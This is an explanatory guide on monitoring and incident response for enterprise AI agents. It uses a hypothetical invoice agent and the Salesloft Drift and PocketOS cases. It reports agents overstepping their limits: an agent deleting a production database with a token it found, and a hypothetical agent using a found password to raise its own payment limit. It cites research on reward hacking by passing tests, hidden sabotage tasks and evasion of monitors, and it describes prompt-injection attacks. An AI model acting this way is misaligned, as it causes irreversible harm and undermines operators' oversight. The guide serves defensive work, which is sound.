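Anomaly detection compares an agent's current activity with its usual behaviour, such as how many contracts it reads in an hour and where its requests come from. It can reveal attacks that nobody thought to write a rule for, including the use of a stolen credential. But unusual activity often has an innocent cause. If most suppliers send their invoices on the last day of the month, the invoice agent's activity will look abnormal every month. A new model version may also suddenly change the agent's behaviour. The company needs several weeks of history to establish what is usual, and if an attacker was already active in those weeks, the software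 will treat the attack as normal.

A decoy credential is a fake password or API key that opens nothing and no legitimate job uses. The company leaves it where a thief would look, such as in an old support ticket, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. Decoys cost little and give few false alarms, but they reveal only attackers who try them, so they would not catch someone who redirected a payment without using one. An agent with wide access might also find a decoy and try it while looking for a way around an error. That would not be an attack, but the agent's owner should still know about it.

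The most flexible method is to have a second model review what the agent does. The second model reads the user's request, the proposed tool call and some of the surrounding text, and rates how suspicious they look together. It might flag a case where a buyer asked about a delivery date and the agent opened forty contracts, a mismatch that is hard to express as a rule. It may miss false data that looks genuine, and an attacker's text could mislead it as well as the agent. This method is also the most expensive. If a company's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day and the second model reads 5,000 tokens for each, it reads a billion tokens a day, which costs $1,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

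### Measured detection rates

A company can easily test its own rules and decoys, but the accuracy of model-based detectors is harder to establish, and published results vary widely.

The monitoring model that Choi and colleagues tested referred only 13% of the false-data attacks to a person. Filters do better against attacks that contain instructions, but in tests by Ma and colleagues they stopped fewer once attackers adapted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 defences, including several detectors. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original studies had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

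Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested in *SHADE-Arena* whether a model can spot an agent that misbehaves without an outside attacker. They gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then had other models read the record and rate how suspicious it was. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen harmful record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 87% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

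Monitoring an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions can make misbehaviour considerably easier to detect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor with access only to the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that also had access to its reasoning caught 95%. Companies that get only a summary of a model's reasoning from their supplier may not see the same benefit.

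Any of these rates can fall once attackers learn what a detector catches and adapt. The 2025 studies also used models that are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current monitors or agents. Harmful cases make up a much larger share of such tests than of a company's ordinary traffic, which affects how many of a detector's alerts are real.

### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. The general formula is:

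share of alerts that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of calls that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If the company reduces f to 0.01%, the detector produces about 20 false alerts a day, and 31% of its alerts are real. Raising d to 100% instead would add one real alert a day without reducing the 1,000 false ones.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the original detector creates 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 analysts. The company could group the alerts by task. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks a day with 20 calls each, and the 10 malicious calls come from two attacks of five calls each. If the false alarms fall at random, they will affect about 954 separate tasks, so grouping hardly reduces the work. Grouping helps much more when one odd but harmless task sets off dozens of alerts, because an analyst can close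 them together.

The company could also investigate only tasks with at least two alerts. Random false alarms would then produce about 45 cases a day, and the detector would almost certainly still find both attacks. But this rule would miss an attack that needs only one malicious call, such as a fraudulent payment.

Adding context is often safer. Perhaps only 5% of calls can move money, change an important record or send data outside the company. If the detector checks only those 10,000 calls and they include all the malicious ones, the false alerts fall to about 50. But the company would learn of an attack later, because the detector would ignore what the agent reads before it acts.

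| Method | True alerts or cases | False alerts or cases | Share that are real | Daily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call, 0.5% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Every call, 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 20 | 31% | 5 hours |
| Tasks with any alert | 2 | 954 | 0.2% | 159 hours |
| Tasks with at least two alerts | 2 | 45 | 4% | 8 hours |
| Only calls with serious effects | 9 | 50 | 15% | 10 hours |

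The last three rows keep the 0.5% false alarm rate and assume that the detector's errors are independent, but a real detector may miss every call in an attack for the same reason.

Context can also shorten each check. If the alert shows the account on file, the account requested and the user's instruction, an analyst might need two minutes instead of ten, which would cut the first row's work to 34 hours. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends ranking incidents by severity, how far the damage could spread, legal exposure and the effect on customers. For the invoice agent, an alert about a payment awaiting release should come before one about an unusual contract search.

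The same detector would be practical for the invoice agent alone. At about 1,000 tool calls a day, it would raise five false alarms, which would take less than an hour to handle. Companies should therefore be careful about extending a detector to all their agents after a successful trial on one.

### Choosing which attacks to detect

A SOC also needs a way to find attacks that none of its alerts cover. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS for this purpose. It groups attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). An analyst can label each alert with the technique it detects, then look for techniques without alerts.

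The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques in September 2025, and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* gives 101 for August 2026. Many of the new techniques concern agents, which partly addresses the six agencies' warning that such catalogues may miss agent-specific attacks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

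The table applies four techniques to the invoice agent. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* and *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* define tool poisoning and exfiltration. Zenity, a security company that contributes to ATLAS, describes the credential technique.

| ATLAS technique | Possible attack on the invoice agent | Useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | A hidden line in an invoice names a different bank account | The payment system refuses the account |
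| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Someone alters the purchasing connector's description so that the agent sends it contract text | The description's hash changes |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | The agent searches the mailbox for passwords | Someone uses a decoy password |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The agent writes contract prices in the reference line of a payment to a rival supplier | The reference line contains more than an invoice number |

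No company can write good alerts for 101 techniques at once. ATLAS helps companies prioritise by rating the evidence for each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. "Feasible" means researchers have made it work, while "realised" means attackers have used it in a real incident. The manufacturer could start with realised techniques that could affect payments. MITRE CTID (2026), a MITRE research centre, mapped attacks on the personal agent OpenClaw and looked for techniques that attackers repeatedly depend on. An alert for one of these can catch several kinds of attack.

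ATLAS is more useful for describing attacks than for detecting them. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, does not yet link either of the two agent techniques cited above to files, records or other objects that defenders could monitor. Labelling an alert with a technique also does not show that the alert is accurate, so a chart can make a technique look covered when its only detection rule is a poor one.

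A company with AI agents needs both ATLAS and ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, because an attacker can steal an agent's credentials without touching its model. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October version of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques.

### The Salesloft Drift compromise

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens for Drift, a chatbot belonging to the sales software company Salesloft, to get into customers' Salesforce accounts. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from 8 August or earlier to at least 18 August. They say the attackers mainly wanted credentials and searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys.

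Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. For example, CyberScoop includes the identity company Okta among the 700 or so targets, but the attackers failed to get into Okta's Salesforce account.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed timeline from a victim. The table combines it with investigation findings from Google's security firm Mandiant, published in Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

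| Date in 2025 | What happened | Who had the records |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder downloaded code from Salesloft's GitHub account and added a guest user | Salesloft |
| After that | The intruder entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens | Salesloft |
| 12 August | Someone signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential | Salesforce and Cloudflare |
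| 13–14 August | The intruder listed the kinds of records there, counted them and studied how support cases worked | Salesforce and Cloudflare |
| 17 August | The intruder exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes | Salesforce and Cloudflare |
| 20 August | Salesloft cancelled the tokens | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare | |

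First-hand accounts suggest that the attackers' requests could be distinguished from Drift's normal ones, although Srinivasan and Rao say they could not. Larsen and colleagues list many requests from Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and some from software that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a published set of addresses, so customers could identify the attackers' requests by their origin even though the tokens were genuine.

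An alert for any address outside Drift's list could have fired at the intruder's first sign-in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, four and a half days before the main export. An alert for Tor alone would not have helped, because the intruder connected from two ordinary cloud providers. An alert on the size of the export would probably have come too late for an analyst to stop it.

A valid token did not raise an alarm because, in most cases, nobody had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's requests only from expected IP addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that Salesforce rejected the stolen token for Okta's account because Okta had restricted which addresses could connect. Okta sells identity products, but this control was a Salesforce setting. Okta adds that many online services don't offer one like it.

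Okta found the failed attempts in its logs after hearing about the compromise. An alert on the first rejected token could have warned Okta, and perhaps Salesloft's other customers, several days earlier. Attempts to use a valid credential from a forbidden address are rare enough to justify calling the supplier immediately.

The evidence was also split between companies. Salesloft could see the intrusion into its own systems but not everything the attackers did with the tokens in customers' accounts. Each customer could see only its own records, in which a new address might have looked like routine maintenance by Drift. Salesforce was better placed to notice the same software querying hundreds of customers' accounts. Cloudflare says that logs of traffic between two outside services are hard to collect, but that SOCs need them.

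Decoys might have worked well here, because the attackers wanted credentials. A fake cloud key in an old support case would have raised an alert if they had tried it. The token of a customer that no longer used Drift could have served a similar purpose, because any request with it should have been suspicious. Trend Micro reports that the attackers breached SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, and infers that nobody had deactivated its token.

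In late October 2025, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, attackers again used stolen tokens to reach customers' Salesforce accounts, this time from another application, Gainsight. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and again the attackers did not get in.

The manufacturer can apply the same control to the invoice agent. The payment system should accept the agent's credential only from the company's own servers, and the SOC should get an alert whenever the system rejects an attempt to use it from elsewhere. The rule needs updating when the servers move, but otherwise it should cause very few false alarms.

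### Errors without an attacker

The invoice agent can also misread an amount, pay the wrong supplier or slowly get worse after a model update. Security alerts may miss all of these because the agent is using its own tools from its own server.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues identify six kinds of monitoring for AI systems in use. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025. The table pairs each kind with a question about the invoice agent and some of the difficulties they found.

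| Kind of monitoring | Question for the invoice agent | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still read invoices correctly? | Few reliable answers to compare with; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is it available, and do its logs arrive? | Logs are scattered across systems |
| Human factors | Do employees understand its drafts and check them? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
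| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? | Some models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and company policy? | Rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people outside the company? | Incident logs can miss harm spread across many people |

The NIST report documents what practitioners find difficult. It does not measure how well any method works or recommend how often to check. Its participants disagreed about basic questions, such as whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous.

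The manufacturer can usually establish the correct answer for an invoice, so an employee could compare 20 randomly chosen drafts a day with the original documents. If 1% of drafts contain an error, one day's sample has an 18% chance of including at least one. Over 20 working days, the chance rises to 98%. Random checks are therefore better for measuring an error rate than for stopping a particular bad payment.

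The company can also count how many drafts employees correct. Suppose they normally correct 4 of the 200 drafts each day, but correct 12 on the day after a model update. Random variation would produce a count that high only about once in a thousand days, so the product team should investigate the update. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or employees may have stopped checking. Planting test payments with known errors can help show which.

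Suppliers' complaints also provide evidence, but they arrive late. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a way for users, staff and vendors to report problems. Accounts payable should answer complaints about missing payments and also pass them to the SOC, since three in one week may have a common cause.

### Who tunes the alerts

SOC analysts know a great deal about stolen passwords but may never have done the business work that agents do, such as processing invoices. If an agent opens 60 contracts in an hour, they can't tell whether it is leaking prices or helping with the annual price review. Srinivasan and Rao say, without giving survey figures, that most SOCs could not tell what their company's AI coding assistants did the day before.

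Rao and colleagues found that practitioners had not settled who should monitor AI systems or who should act on the results. One workshop participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could have blind spots and be too confident in their monitoring. Hiring an AI expert would help investigate a suspicious model, but would not help much in judging whether a payment to a new supplier makes sense.

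The manufacturer could divide the work according to what each team knows. The product team lists the agent's normal tools, volumes and busy periods, and tells the SOC before changing them. The SOC turns this information into alerts and responds to them. The accounts payable manager names someone the SOC can phone to check whether a payment is legitimate. Every alert should include what happened, why it is unusual and whom to call, so that an analyst on a night shift can use it without knowing the application.

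Analysts should record whether each alert was real, and the SOC and the product team can review the results every week. If a rule has produced 50 alerts and none was real, they should narrow it or add context. But fewer alerts mean less work for the SOC and fewer interruptions for the product team, so either may be tempted to silence a rule that is merely inconvenient. Switching off an alert for a serious attack should therefore require the security chief's approval, which should expire after a fixed time.

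An alert that never fires may also be broken. A renamed log field can stop a rule from firing, and the SOC may assume that nothing is wrong. The teams should regularly trigger each important alert deliberately, for example by sending a test invoice with a hidden instruction or using a decoy password. Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE's early work on reusable tests of this kind, which began with prompt injection against company chatbots.

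The tests should measure how long an alert takes to reach an analyst as well as whether it appears. An alert that arrives eight minutes after the event may help with a slow search through contracts but not with a three-minute export. For actions that fast, the gateway or the payment system has to hold the request while someone checks it.

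## Responding to an AI incident

When an alert turns out to be real, the company has to stop the harm and work out what kind of incident it faces, which determines who should lead. A security analyst can trace a forged invoice but is the wrong person to question an employee suspected of fraud or to repair a model that misreads decimal points.

### Four kinds of incident

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two groups of AI incident at a NIST workshop in May. In the first, someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, although nobody has broken its security. US agencies defined another kind, the control incident, in October. The manufacturer could assign leaders like this:

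| Class | Example | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A hidden line in an invoice makes the agent name a criminal's account | Security operations centre |
| Misuse | An employee has the agent prepare payments to a company the employee secretly owns | Internal investigators, with legal staff |
| Malfunction | After a model update, the agent reads $1,250.00 as $125,000 | Product team, with accounts payable |
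| Control incident | The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to raise its own payment limit | Security chief, with the product team |

The classes overlap. At the same workshop, Sean McGregor argued that misuse becomes a security incident if the system has guardrails meant to block the request. A buyer who talks the invoice agent into revealing another department's contracts has misused it and also bypassed its access controls.

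The class of an incident may also be unclear at first. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) notes that many AI incidents first look like ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and only later analysis points to the AI system. The SOC should therefore lead every incident until someone has enough evidence to hand it over.

### What counts as a control incident

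NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents on 16 October 2026. The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or keep people in control (National Law Review, 2026). A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it. If the invoice agent tried the administrator's password but it had expired, that would probably be a near-miss.

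An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a hidden line of text makes the agent name a criminal's account, the agent is following the criminal's instruction, so the agencies do not count the result as a control incident. A control incident originates with the agent, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target.

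The distinction is useful because the repairs differ. After a prompt injection, engineers can block the route the injected text took and search for other copies of the text. After a control incident, there is no attacker to block, and other agents that use the same model may do the same thing, so the company has to check them too.

TechRadar's opinion article objects that the definition leaves out hijacked agents, a serious problem for companies that use AI. But existing guidance on cyberattacks covers hijacked agents, so companies have a procedure to follow. A more practical difficulty is that investigators may have to read the text the model received to tell whether an agent was hijacked or acted on its own, and they should contain the agent before doing so.

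### Who declares the incident and who decides

The Coalition for Secure AI's incident response framework of October 2025 adapts NIST's general incident guidance for AI. Its plan has five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. It also offers a sample division of roles for companies to adapt.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
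|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the final report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

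The matrix has no column for the business owner, so nobody in it can say what it would cost to stop paying suppliers for a day. Saul recommends that, before an incident, the company list the ways to contain each component, the business cost of each way and who may accept that cost. Approval should depend on business impact as well as technical severity.

Two other entries need changing for the invoice agent. A SOC analyst will usually see the alert before an AI engineer does, so the analyst should be able to declare the incident. Consulting lawyers before taking the model offline could delay the shutdown by several minutes while payments continue. The manufacturer could let the analyst stop the agent's payments immediately, tell the lawyers afterwards, and require the finance director's approval only if the stoppage lasts more than four hours.

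### Preserving evidence while stopping the harm

The coalition advises making forensic copies before containing an incident, including copies of the model and any database the agent searches. This is sensible for a slow leak, but it would be a mistake to delay containment by twenty minutes to copy files while an agent is redirecting money.

The manufacturer can avoid the conflict by containing the agent from outside. The payment system rejects the agent's requests, the network blocks its connections, and engineers pause its process without closing it. They can then copy its working memory, stored notes, instructions and unfinished jobs before restarting it, since a restart might erase some of these. If a supplier runs the model, the manufacturer cannot copy it, so it should record the exact version and ask the supplier to keep that version.

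The October practices also call for keeping a record of the requests that systems refused. Refused payments, for example, may show what an agent was trying to do beyond the payments it completed.

### Comparing ways to contain an agent

The times below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared and tested each option on the invoice agent.

| Option | Time to take effect | What still works | Business cost and risk |
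|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool, such as drafting payments | Seconds | Matching invoices, answering buyers | Employees draft payments; the agent may reach the same system another way |
| Make the agent read-only | Seconds to minutes | Answering buyers | Employees update all records; the agent can still reveal what it reads |
| Revoke its credentials | Up to the remaining life of its tokens | Nothing that requires signing in | Jobs stop halfway |
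| Return to an earlier model | Minutes to hours, including tests | Everything, on the older model | Does not help if a document or a permission caused the problem |
| Stop everything | Seconds | Nothing | Suppliers wait for payment; restarting may take hours |

Disconnecting the agent's server may not contain it. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop warned that an agent can act through several connected services, so they wanted containment to be based on the agent's permissions rather than its location. If the invoice agent has started a duplicate checker on another machine, the company has to withdraw the checker's permissions too.

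Saul says that killing an agent to contain an incident can corrupt data that other systems depend on, and that the response sometimes causes more damage than the attacker, but gives no figures. For example, if engineers kill the invoice agent after it has drafted a payment but before it has marked the invoice as handled, another copy may draft the same payment. Payment identifiers built from the supplier and invoice numbers would prevent that.

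The right option also depends on the agent's design. The coalition recommends isolating the suspect source if the agent retrieves documents, and resetting its memory if it keeps notes between jobs. If a hidden line made the invoice agent save the note "supplier 4417 has changed banks", replacing the agent's credentials and restarting it would not remove the note.

For the invoice agent, the best first step is usually to have the payment system refuse its drafts. This takes effect on the next request and causes little disruption, since employees can draft urgent payments themselves. Revoking every credential makes sense if someone may have stolen one, or if the agent has already found a way around a control. Changing the model should wait until tests suggest that it is at fault.

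### How much an agent can do before it stops

Suppose the invoice agent starts misbehaving at 14:00 and takes 40 actions a minute. An alert reaches an analyst at 14:12. The analyst and the incident commander discuss it until 14:20, then stop the authorisation server from issuing more tokens. The agent renewed its ten-minute token just before that, so it keeps working until 14:30.

actions = rate × (detection time + decision time + remaining token life)

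40 × (12 + 8 + 10) = 1,200

The remaining token life used here is the worst case. If the token had the average five minutes left, the agent could take 1,000 actions. The table starts from the worst case and shows the effect of different changes.

| Change | Minutes | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,200 |
| The analyst may stop the agent alone and decides in 1 minute | 23 | 920 |
| The payment system rejects cancelled tokens immediately | 20 | 800 |
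| The alert arrives after 2 minutes | 20 | 800 |
| All three changes above | 3 | 120 |
| A limit of 4 actions a minute, and no other change | 30 | 120 |

A limit on the agent's speed therefore achieves as much as the other three changes together. It would also have little effect on normal work, because the agent usually makes 1,000 tool calls in an eight-hour day, or about two a minute. The company would need to let work queue at the end of the month and apply the limit to all copies of the agent combined.

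The limit helps only if the slower activity is still detected quickly. A burst of 40 actions a minute is twenty times the normal rate and should trigger an alert quickly, but four a minute may look like normal use on a busy afternoon. If the slower activity went unnoticed for five hours, the agent could take 4 × (300 + 8 + 10) = 1,272 actions, slightly more than before. The manufacturer therefore needs detection rules based on what the agent does as well as how often it acts.

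The total also doesn't show how much harm each action did or whether it can be undone. An employee can delete a false draft in seconds. A bank may be able to recall a payment if the recipient has not moved the money, but often it cannot. Once a supplier has seen a rival's prices, the disclosure cannot be undone. If 1,190 of the 1,200 actions were searches within the company and ten were payments, the payments would probably account for most of the loss. Such actions are especially worth slowing down, for example by holding the first payment to any new account for a day.

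### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent can cause an incident with a single action and no attacker, as one did at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident from the customer's side. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its credentials did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and used an API token the agent had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage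 web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately.

The two accounts disagree about the token and the backups. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Crane believed the backups had disappeared with the volume, and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

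Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later still did not know whether the data was recoverable. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and has since extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through the programming interface.

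The case fits the later definition of a control incident because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, but the rule Crane quotes mentions only commands in Git, a tool for managing code. The case would still qualify, because the definition includes implicit limits, and few operators would think they had to forbid a test job from deleting the live database.

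When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is plausible, but Railway's record of the request is much stronger evidence. Crane and Railway agree on the main facts, although each had reasons to emphasise the other's mistakes, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product.

A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion of the database, and a delay on deletion would have made it easy to reverse. Faster containment would not have helped, because the deletion was complete before anyone could have read an alert. A quick answer from Railway about recovery would at least have spared PocketOS some of the emergency work.

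### Investigating the cause and removing it

A playbook sets out in advance how to respond to one kind of incident. The coalition's framework includes several, written in CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out some of the steps. Its playbook for prompt injection works as follows.

1. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known patterns of attack.
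2. If it finds one, the next step depends on where the text came from.
3. For a user's message, the software suspends the session and asks a person to review it.
4. For a retrieved document, it applies stricter checks to the document or removes the harmful content.
5. For the agent's own settings, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
6. In each case, it then alerts the SOC and records the incident.

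The playbook's fourth step would apply to the invoice with the hidden line. The playbook calls for cleaning the document but not for checking whether the agent has already acted on it. It also has no step for keeping a copy of the original text, although the framework elsewhere recommends preserving evidence.

The manufacturer could add steps that hold every draft the agent made after reading the invoice, save the original file, and search other invoices for the same sentence. The playbook also needs technical work because it uses a playbook type and a step type that are not in the framework's own lists for CACAO. Software that follows the standard strictly might reject it.

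Investigators may want a model to help them read hundreds of traces. The October practices advise having people verify the key facts and using models from a different family to cross-check them. A model from the same family might share the fault under investigation.

To remove the cause, staff would delete the bad invoice, correct any supplier record the attack changed, delete notes the agent saved, replace credentials it could have exposed and compare every payment from the affected period with the original documents. The coalition recommends then trying to reproduce the attack. If the hidden line still works when a tester rewords it, the cause is still there.

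### The ten US practices and Japan's approach

The US practices cover the whole response, in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and the organisation | Assume the agent will find a forgotten password |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Try to mislead the monitoring model with text in an invoice |
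| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit or shut down the activity | Pause other agents that use the same model |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | Notify affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Tell the supplier whose payment went astray |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA singled out unreleased systems with "reduced safeguards". This focus explains some of the advice, such as watching for an agent that copies its own model weights, which would matter little to a company that uses a hosted model.

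The recovery practice is the most useful to the manufacturer. Before restarting, the operator rebuilds the system from versions it has verified, checks that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and records who accepted the remaining risk. It also replays the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it. The manufacturer should replay the hidden line many times, because the model's behaviour varies between runs.

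Japan's AI Safety Institute first asks how well staff can see what an AI system is doing and how precisely they can control it. Staff who can see a fault but not intervene can only watch, while those who can intervene without seeing the cause tend to shut down too much. The institute wants companies to have both abilities so that they can isolate the smallest faulty part and keep everything else running.

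One of its hypothetical cases resembles the invoice agent. A company's planning agent reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment at night, which leaves before anyone notices. The model's developer says the model is normal, the supplier of the service reports an unexpected command, and nobody establishes the cause. In the better version, software detects the abnormal command, blocks that one shipment and lets the agent's other work continue.

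The institute would eventually have an AI system decide what to isolate. This could cut the eight minutes of discussion in the invoice timeline to seconds, but a hidden instruction might also mislead the AI system making the decision. The US practices address this danger by treating anything a monitored model writes as a possible attack on the monitor. The Japanese document describes a concept without testing it, and the US practices likewise rest on the agencies' experience and judgement.

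The two approaches differ most on how much to stop. The institute wants to avoid shutting down a whole system, while the US agencies recommend automatically stopping the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Each suits its setting, since pausing a test usually disrupts a laboratory less than halting payments disrupts a manufacturer. The manufacturer could isolate one part of the system when it knows the cause and the agent has stayed within its permissions. If the agent has found a way around a control, it may respond to a partial block by looking for another route, so a full stop is safer.

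### NIST's plan to revise its incident guidance

Companies that use AI agents but do not build them still lack official US guidance written for them. NIST's main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, dates from 2004 and was revised in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The current version treats incident response as part of an organisation's wider management of cyber risk.

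NIST plans to update the guide to cover AI, according to IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. MeriTalk describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. An incident like the deletion of PocketOS's database would belong in Part B, which NIST has not yet committed to writing.

Some basic questions are also open. Nelson asked which real incidents show a need for new guidance, and what to do about attacks in which only the attacker uses AI. For instance, a phishing email written by AI may need the same response as any other. Until NIST answers these questions, a company can follow the existing guide for attacks and write its own procedures for malfunctions and control incidents.

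### Reporting and suppliers' contracts

The company may have to report an incident to regulators, customers and the people whose data leaked. The coalition points out that deadlines vary by country, industry and type of data, so lawyers should list the ones that apply before an incident happens. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets CIRCIA Town Hall Meetings for June 15-18*, a planned US rule would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report certain incidents and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA had not finished the rule when the article was published. It consulted critical manufacturing companies, so the manufacturer should check whether the final version covers it.

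Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to an authority from voluntary sharing, through which developers, researchers and governments continue to exchange lessons. The October practices encourage both, including voluntary reports of near-misses that explain what the agent did and why.

A supplier may know about an incident long before its customer does. TechRadar's article reports that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. A customer that kept its logs for the common 90 days would have had six days left to save the evidence. The article also notes that the October practices call for laboratories to revoke only the credentials they control, so an affected company has to find and revoke its own.

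Besides access to logs, a contract with a supplier should therefore settle:

- how many hours the supplier has to report a suspected incident, including one that began in its own tests
- a contact who can act at any hour
- which of the two companies may suspend the agent, and who pays for the interruption
- how soon the supplier must say whether it can recover lost data
- whether the customer may share the supplier's records with investigators and other victims

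National Law Review also advises companies to consider having lawyers direct the investigation, which may protect some documents from disclosure in court. Lawyers and engineers should agree before an incident on what staff can share immediately, because a supplier that waits a week for legal approval may leave other customers exposed.

### Practising the response

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. The article does not separate attacks from errors or small losses from large ones, but incidents are evidently common enough to prepare for.

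The coalition recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, and technical drills in which they contain and restore a system. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has designed a 60-minute tabletop exercise. Saul advises including machine learning engineers and business owners, since security staff may not know what a shutdown would break.

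The manufacturer could begin with a technical drill at two in the morning. A tester causes a copy of the invoice agent to misbehave in a test environment, but doesn't tell the analyst on duty what kind of incident it is. The organisers record the times of the alert and the decision, and when the test payment system refuses the agent's last request. If the alert takes 25 minutes instead of the expected 12, the agent could take 1,720 actions instead of 1,200.

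Each drill should use a different scenario. If every drill involves a hidden instruction, staff will learn to look for an attacker and may waste an hour on that when the agent has only misread a number. In one drill the finance director should be unreachable, and another should start with a call from a supplier instead of an alert. At least once a year, the team should also fully restore the agent from backup, because an untested backup may be missing or three months old.

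## Checking that the arrangement works and meets outside requirements

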